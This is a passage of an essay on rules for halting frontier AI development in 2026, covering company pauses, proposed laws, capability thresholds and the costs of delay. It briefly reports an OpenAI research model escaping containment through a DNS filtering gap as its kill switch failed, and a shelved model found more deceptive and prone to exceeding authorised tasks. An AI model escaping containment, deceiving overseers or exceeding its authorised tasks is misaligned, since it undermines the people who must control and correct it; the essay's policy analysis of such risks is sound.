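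On 20 September another model escaped containment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numbers, and the company's kill switch failed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes the gap as a configuration error that gave the model limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to a different incident, but TechSpot reports that OpenAI itself attributes it to the escape.

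This time OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The September pause ended as a halt rule would require, after OpenAI had repaired the safeguard, although the company itself decided that the repair was good enough. Both pauses began only because a model had already escaped, whereas a rule that placed the burden of proof on the developer would have required OpenAI to show that the sandbox was secure before training the model inside it. OpenAI moved towards that position during the second pause, when it called for safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued.

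OpenAI came closer to following a halt rule when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said that the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI acted on test results, without anyone outside the company having been harmed. But those results were evidence of danger, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would also have held back a model whose results were merely inconclusive. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it lost a few weeks and one version of the product.

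No incident prompted Anthropic's halts in November. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that the company delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January because it had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it then had. He also denies that there was any credible concern about an incident. Of all the halts in 2026, this delay and Anthropic's pause on general releases, which is to last until its misuse filters improve, most clearly began because safety measures were not yet good enough.

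Both have gaps that a binding rule would have to fill. Anthropic has not published the standard for the next generation, so outsiders cannot check in January whether the company has met it. Lotz reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, but the company alone would decide whether it was. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent the following weeks refining them anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose such a trick. Anthropic does have something to lose by delaying, because it had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement.

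The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model in capabilities research is a very short moratorium, because it ends on schedule whatever the company has learned about the model. Anthropic would need to add a condition for ending the wait, such as a completed safety review, to turn it into a halt rule.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Yet the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or roughly 5 to 7 percent of its length. Lifland adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over AI research, delaying the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to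 90 days, the range Amodei wants the law to start with, would delay it by three and a half to five months.

These figures measure how much time a halt gives the world, but Anthropic stopped pretraining for six weeks mainly to protect its weights and improve its alignment training. If it has done both by January, the delay will have succeeded even though dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same date. Otherwise, the delay will have achieved very little.

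### Amodei's promise to stop

In the same essay, Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic ever concluded that AI could not be built safely. This promise goes further than anything in version 3.0, but it applies only in extreme circumstances. It would not apply if Anthropic decided that its current model was dangerous and that nobody yet knew how to make it safe, but still believed that somebody eventually would.

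The promise also allows for a great deal of doubt. One reader of StanislavKrym's post recalled that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 15 to 25 percent. The reader thought Anthropic's position was rational, because if the company sees an 80 percent chance of things going well when it leads and a 60 percent chance when somebody else does, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome. This is the collective-action argument again, with the company judging both its own safety and its rivals'.

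Eighty percent is below the standard of proof worked out earlier, even for a harm only ten times as bad as delay. Only someone who thinks delay is very dangerous could accept that figure.

Amodei's promise puts the burden of proof on those who want Anthropic to stop. They would have to convince its leaders that safe AI cannot be achieved, which is much harder than showing that a particular safeguard fails. Anthropic has begun to embed evaluators in the company, with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could supply some of the evidence, but the company would still decide whether to believe it.

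## Proposals to make the rule binding

A company can rewrite its own policy, so a voluntary promise to halt lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Campaigners, lawmakers and some developers have therefore proposed rules that no single company could change. The proposals differ most in who bears the burden of proof and what they have to prove.

Some proposals would require developers to show that more powerful AI is safe before they build it. The open letter of March 2023 and the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 are short public calls of this kind, and two longer plans give the details. Miotti (2023) wrote *Taking control* for the campaign group Control AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded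 and Soares leads.

In the US Congress, the main bill on frontier AI and a draft by Anthropic would let developers go ahead unless the government could show that a model was dangerous. The state laws enacted so far mostly require companies to publish information.

Most of these rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Miotti estimated that training the original ChatGPT took around 10²⁴ operations. The American laws and bills start at 10²⁶, a hundred times as much.

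| Proposal | Trigger | What stops | Who judges | Burden of proof | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (2023) | More powerful than GPT-4 | Training | Outside experts | Developers | No pause followed |
| *Taking control* (2023) | Two levels of training compute | Training | Regulators and an international body | Developers | Proposal |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Superintelligence | Development | Scientists and the public | Those who want to build it | Public call |
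| MIRI's draft agreement (2025) | 10²⁴ operations | Training and some research | A council led by the US and China | Those who want to resume | Proposal |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Release and most use | The developer, then a court | The state, in court | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU code of practice | Usually 10²⁵ operations | Development, release and use | The developer, then the European Commission | Mostly the developer | In force for signatories |
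| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody | SB 53 in force, RAISE from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release and internal use | Commerce secretary | Government | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of listed harms | Release and use | Federal court | Government | Under revision |
| Amodei's principles | Unacceptable risk | Training, internal use and release | Government | Government | Outline |
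| OpenAI's limits | An agreed level of ability | Going beyond that level | To be agreed | Developers | Proposal |

### Calls for an international halt

"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the 2023 open letter, called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers and independent experts were to use the time to agree on safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also sets a more general condition, that developers should build powerful systems only once they have good reason to be confident that the risks are manageable.

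That condition is a halt rule, but the proposal tied it to a number of months and did not specify what should happen if the time ran out before anyone had agreed on protocols. One developer could not have met the condition alone, because the protocols had to be shared across the industry and audited by outside experts.

Writing for the governments that met at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Miotti proposed two limits on training compute. Only a new international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could train models above the upper limit, initially 10²⁴ operations. To train a model between the limits, a company would first have to convince a regulator, with positive evidence of safety, that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Below the lower limit, for which he gave no number, companies could continue as before.

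The rule for the middle band is an ordinary halt rule, and a single company could satisfy it. Miotti suggests that the company could show, for example, that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that bypassing its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. But he concedes that experts do not know how to show safety of this kind, so a strict regulator would at first have had to refuse everyone.

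Above the upper limit, a company could do nothing to end the halt. Only MAGIC could exceed the limit, once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it could do so safely. Governments would also practise stopping AI. In one of Miotti's drills, officials would test their ability to have OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. Such drills have looked more useful since September 2026, when OpenAI's own kill switch failed during a real escape. A companion draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

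The Statement on Superintelligence, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that such AI can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Russell, who signed, described the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense.

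Both conditions depend on what other people think, so a developer with an excellent safety case might still fail to convince scientists. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The statement also does not specify how many scientists must agree to form a consensus.

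The condition about the public concerns permission as well as safety, so it supplies the consent that the argument for barring a capability requires. The drawback is that the ban would continue if the public wrongly believed that a safe system was dangerous. Barnett saw the same drawback in surveys about genetically modified food.

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to show how such a ban could work. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. People could keep using existing models. The 10²⁴ limit was already below the frontier in 2025. Training the open model DeepSeek-R1 had taken about four times as many operations.

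Inspectors would enforce the limit by tracking AI chips. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Working at half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need two to four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly break the limit.

The coalition would also restrict some research, because more efficient training methods would otherwise make the limit ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations now. The smaller run would not require approval or even monitoring. The coalition would therefore have to keep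 lowering its limits, eventually to what an ordinary computer can do, or stop the research that makes training more efficient.

Scher and colleagues' conditions for lifting the halt might include a field of alignment research with years of success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. No company could meet these conditions alone, and Scher and colleagues think the halt could last decades. In practice, the governments on the agreement's council would decide when to resume.

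The 2025 draft treaty relies on governments acting before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once a model can cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research, limiting training is not enough, and inspectors also have to control how people run existing models. AI has already begun to speed up the development of its successors, so a treaty signed now would probably need more intrusive controls than those in the draft.

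Conditions that only a whole field can meet also weaken the incentive to do safety research. Under an ordinary halt rule, a company that builds the missing safeguard can sell its model while its rivals wait. If the halt ends for everyone at the same time, the rivals gain as much from the research as the company that paid for it, so each company has a reason to let another pay. Governments would probably have to fund much of the work. But a collective condition protects against one company persuading one regulator with a bad argument, which can happen under an ordinary halt rule.

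### State laws and the European code

Lawmakers have mostly regulated the release of models, not their training. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that regulating release is too late, because a dangerous model can leak from a company that never meant to release it, as Meta's LLaMA did in 2023. It recommends requiring safety guarantees before development starts.

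California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If there was an "unreasonable risk" of such a harm, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, testing and complying with the law.

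Under this bill, the company with the leaky bioweapon filter could not have justified releasing its model merely by showing that no better filter existed. It could still have argued that the risk was reasonable, since courts often consider what precautions were available. The company would have made the first judgement, and if the state's attorney general disagreed, he would have had to sue and prove the violation. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or $10 million if the compute cost $100 million, but a court could also have ordered the company to stop.

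The first version of the bill put more of the burden on developers. A developer was exempt from most of its duties only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or would come close to having, a hazardous capability.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used in a risky setting. This is a fair criticism of how the bill determined which models to cover, but not of the duty to hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

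New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's SB 53. From January 2027, the act will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

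SB 53 has required much the same in California since January 2026, and gives companies 15 days to report most incidents. Neither law lets officials stop a model because it is unsafe. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking a promise in its own framework, but the company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in SB 53 prevented it from doing so.

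In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends these laws, both of which Anthropic supported, as the right approach for a time when nobody knew what form the risks would take. He thinks the risks are now clear enough to justify binding rules.

The European Union already has something close to a halt rule in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Each company that signs sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, including a safety margin, and promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the model meets them. If a model doesn't meet the criteria, or soon won't, the company must make the risk acceptable before it proceeds, for example by adding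 safeguards or withdrawing the model. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its conclusion and describes the conditions that would invalidate the justification.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers development as well as release, requires a safety margin, and makes the developer supply the evidence. Its weakness is that the developer also writes the criteria and is the first to judge whether they are met, as under the Seoul commitments. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused, though companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU AI Act.

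Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code is backed by law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, require providers to restrict or recall them, and impose fines as high as those for failing to mark AI-generated content. But to demand new safeguards, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from its own evaluation, so the burden of proof shifts to the Commission if it disagrees with the company.

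### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026). They introduced it on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in December and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it.

The FRONTIER Act would place more duties on larger developers. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The very largest would also have to hire outside auditors licensed by the Commerce Department.

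The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, reports that a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, and that a final order would generally last up to 90 days but could be renewed. A company that broke an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to ten years in prison.

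Unlike a halt rule, these orders would put the burden of proof on the government, which would have to justify each renewal. The developer would not have to show anything, so a company that still had no working filter could resume on day 91 if the secretary let the order lapse.

The word "imminent" also makes the standard hard to meet. The model in the earlier bioweapon example far exceeded the limit that Buhl and colleagues sketched, but officials would struggle to call an attack imminent if they knew of nobody planning one.

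*The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defined risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The July version of the bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), kept this test. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year but has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes, although its risk is 10,000 times the limit of one in ten million. A developer could therefore defend a missing safeguard by showing how useful the model is.

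*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the government would learn about many more incidents than it could act on. Developers would have to report the loss of control of a model, unauthorised access to its weights, or a model's use of deception to get round their controls, even if nobody was harmed. But the government could intervene only in response to very large dangers. OpenAI would probably have had to report the model that gained limited internet access in September 2026, but the secretary would probably have had no grounds for an order.

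Two other bills have different triggers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced after an earlier escape by OpenAI's models, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced systems. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action against systems that "could cause catastrophic harm", according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). That seems a lower bar than an imminent risk.

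The other, a Senate bill from 2025, would require the Energy Department to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for dangers such as loss of control and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a developer that deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, and the department could demand the model's code and weights. The developer would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them. The department would then send Congress a plan, which could recommend licensing.

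### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

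Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order, and that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not issuing one.

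The evaluators would also be weaker than the FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors. They would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the department. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

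If the court used the ordinary civil standard, the department would have to show that the model was more likely than not to be dangerous. A model that the judge thought 60 percent likely to be safe would stay on the market. By the formula *H*/(*H* + *D*), this is the right result only if allowing an unsafe model does at most one and a half times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Losing a useful model for a few weeks is a much smaller harm than an attack that could kill thousands of people.

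*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and he compared the procedure to urgent action against dangerous workplaces. He agreed that the bar should not be so high that the government never uses the power. The worry about abuse is reasonable, since export controls had already forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models that year.

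Mowshowitz replies that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while some mistakes with frontier AI would be irreversible. He points out that even in workplace cases, a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He wants the government to be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing the case in court. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders work roughly like this, and they seem the better design because a mistaken order would cost the company some weeks of sales, whereas a slow court case could end after an attack had already happened.

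Critics also objected that the draft would override state laws. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both replace laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, but Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A state could no longer pass a bill like SB 1047. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the company would rewrite part of the bill. Hashim, otherwise very critical, thought the draft's rules on company security, containment failures and automated AI research improved on those in the FRONTIER Act.

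### Amodei's principles

The draft was weaker than what Amodei had asked for in public. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any that fell short of high safety standards. Independent testers would check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, a model could go on sale unless the government determined that its risks were unacceptable. The comparison with aircraft suggests instead that developers should carry the burden of proof, because an aircraft stays on the ground until its maker has shown that it is safe.

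His November essay goes further by proposing that the government be able to block training and internal use as well as release. The danger would have to be "unacceptable" but would not have to be imminent. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but would not require the government to go to court first. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, so they would have to produce evidence regularly. The government would still have to make the case for stopping them.

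One of his ideas, quoted by Lifland, is a halt rule that would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A company whose model crossed a threshold for biology would have to improve its safeguards before continuing, and the government would not need to show that an attack was likely. Lifland prefers limits on research compute, for the reasons Westover gave.

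Amodei's position on state laws also departs from the October draft. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Under his proposal, obeying the federal law would not protect a company from being sued.

The most specific of the principles is a speed limit. A frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones would not be allowed to help improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei aims to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

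Lifland estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The delay to white-collar automation, given earlier, is longer partly because companies would have to wait before using each new generation of models to help build the next. Lifland assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. The delay would be shorter if companies could avoid the rule by releasing many upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the last.

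In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a wait of perhaps nine months. They thought the ideal system would limit risk itself, with independent assessors enforcing the limit, and gave the example of a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would have about an 11 percent chance of causing one. The limit was only an illustration, but it is far looser than the one Buhl and colleagues sketched for a much smaller disaster.

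### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity yardstick

On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a developer could pass one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

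This proposal is a halt rule that puts the burden of proof on developers, which neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft contains. It limits general ability, whereas the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework cover particular dangers such as biological weapons. A general limit works even if nobody has predicted the next danger, but it makes adequacy harder to define because a general measure does not show what the safeguards should protect against. The rule would also be an agreement among developers, so a company could withdraw unless governments made it law.

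Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be part of a word). If *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

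Suppose a text has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

Perplexity has practical advantages as a trigger. An auditor can calculate it without designing a separate test for every danger and can track it during training, so a limit could stop a run before the model is finished.

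Perplexity is much less useful for comparing AI with people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), found that even a small version of GPT-3 predicted text better than their human participants. By this measure, AI surpassed people years before it could do most of their jobs. Developers would therefore need other tests to work out what level of general ability a given perplexity corresponds to.

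Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

A limit on perplexity could miss capability gains that are particularly important for safety. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its perplexity at all. A developer close to the limit could leave its pretrained model unchanged and use the computing power for reinforcement learning. It could also change its training data so that the model predicted the test texts slightly worse but lost few useful skills.

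These objections concern the measure, so the developers could keep the rule and use a broader measure. Lifland and colleagues had already recommended an index that combines many tests, including some private ones that companies could not prepare for. A better index would make the halt harder to avoid, but developers and governments would still have to agree on what safeguards are enough to end it.

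## What a halt could cost: rivals, lost benefits and concentrated power

A binding rule could stop a company that would rather continue, but others would also bear losses. The country that enforced the halt might fall behind a rival, patients might wait longer for treatments, and officials would gain power over a technology that millions of people use. In the error-cost formula, larger losses of this kind raise *D* and *q*, which lowers the standard of proof.

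### Rival states

Suppose the US government stops American developers from building more capable models until their safeguards work, but the Chinese government imposes no such limit. Chinese developers catch up and then take the lead. The world faces the same dangers as before, except that an authoritarian state now has the most powerful AI, and American regulators have no authority over it. In January 2026 Amodei called China the country most likely to overtake the US in AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The argument depends mainly on the premise that Chinese developers would keep improving at about the same speed during an American halt.

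Estimates of the American lead vary widely. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent. Rankings also change quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and other restrictions might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

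All these figures describe the gap when both countries are developing AI at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that the gap that matters for a halt is the one that would exist if the US slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from the US through smuggled chips, espionage, the use of American models and distillation. Distillation means training a model to imitate another model's answers, and the US government has accused Chinese developers of doing it on an industrial scale. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on distillation, an American halt would slow them too, because they would run out of better models to imitate. But they would keep what they had already copied and could continue their own research.

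The US also has far more computing power than China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the advantage at about nine to one and expects it to matter more as AI takes over research, since a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Parrack therefore thinks the US has enough of a lead to slow down. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. In that case, four American companies with equal shares would each have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project.

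A complete halt would also erode this advantage, because training methods keep becoming more efficient. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability halves about every eight months, which is close to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. (Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself.) At that rate, a country with a ninth of the computing power could match a halted leader in about 25 months, provided that it knew the leader's methods. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so catching up could take from 16 months to nearly four years. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a halt, because fewer people and chips would be working on them, though AI researchers might speed them up again.

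On these figures, the US could probably halt alone for a few months without falling behind China, but not for many years. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research at the slowest pace that kept the US from losing.

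An agreement to go slowly may be easier to reach than the usual picture of an arms race suggests. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. Suppose you value a future led by your own country at 1, one led by the rival at 0.5, and a shared one at 0.75. If the rival races, letting it win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, while winning yourself is worth 0.5, so racing is the better choice. But if the rival goes slowly, doing the same is worth 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, which is more than the 0.5 from racing alone.

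Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, so each will try only if he trusts the other to do the same. The result depends on how bad a government thinks it would be for its rival to lead. If a government always values a shared future halfway between one it leads and one its rival leads, racing alone becomes the better choice only when it values the rival's future at less than about 0.11. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will also race whatever its rival does. China's security minister has warned about AI, but ABC News reported that he was mainly worried about political rumours, cyberattacks and threats to the state.

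Trust is difficult because neither side could check everything. Inspectors can find large data centres and trace advanced chips, most of which depend on a few suppliers. A research team looking for better training methods needs much less equipment and is far easier to hide. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty that banned such weapons but had no effective means of verification. Finding every secret AI project would require surveillance that he considers frightening in itself. He still thinks a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling computing power.

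The new restrictions on Chinese developers offer a partial test of how much they depend on American progress. If their models fall well behind once they lose access to American ones, they were relying on it heavily, and a halt would be less risky than it looks. If they keep up, a long halt by the US alone would probably let China take the lead. Huamani reported Altman as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". That is right, but a government also has to consider whether its own restraint would make the world safer.

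### Lives and growth lost to delay

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If a halt delays such cures by a year, many people die who would otherwise have lived, and everyone else waits longer for the economic growth that AI might bring. Investors already take the threat to growth seriously. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that stock markets around the world dipped after four leading developers endorsed a slowdown in September. The argument holds only if the halted systems would soon have prevented many of these deaths without creating a greater danger.

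In 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to calculate the best length of delay, counting only the interests of people alive today. As Carlsmith summarises it, Bostrom assumed that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives, so they would gain from waiting only if the risk from superintelligence fell fast enough to make up for the people who died in the meantime. The best delay depended more on how fast the risk fell than on how high it started, and Bostrom concluded that a delay of more than a few years would usually be too long, even if the initial risk was 99 percent.

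A simplified calculation shows why. Let *r*₀ be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if developers launch it now, *r*₁ the chance if they launch it a year later, and *b* the chance that a person dies during that year of something it would have prevented. Waiting a year improves people's chances if

(1 − *b*)(1 − *r*₁) > 1 − *r*₀.

If *r*₀ is 20 percent and *b* is 0.75 percent, a year's wait is worthwhile if the risk falls below 19.4 percent. If *b* is 2.5 percent, the risk has to fall below 17.9 percent.

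Bostrom used 2.5 percent because people have about 40 years left to live on average. Carlsmith prefers 0.75 percent, which is 60 million deaths a year divided by eight billion people. Carlsmith's figure seems more suitable for a halt of a few years, because most of the deaths in a 40-year average come later. Carlsmith also thinks the survival of civilisation should count for a great deal because of future generations. He puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war, at about 0.1 percent.

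The table below gives the best delay for each of these figures, assuming the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research removes the same share of the remaining risk every year.

| Yearly risk that safe superintelligence would remove | Best delay if research removes 20 percent of the AI risk a year | Best delay if it removes 5 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent (people alive today, Bostrom's figure) | 3 years | None |
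| 0.75 percent (people alive today, Carlsmith's figure) | 8 years | 9 years |
| 0.1 percent (survival of civilisation) | 17 years | 46 years |

The answer ranges from no delay to 46 years, even though every case starts with the same danger from AI. Someone who cares mainly about future generations will accept a much longer halt than someone who counts only people alive today. These calculations also assume that the other risk stays constant and that superintelligence would remove all of it. Waiting does less harm if weaker AI helps doctors cure diseases during the halt, and more if it makes biological weapons easier to build.

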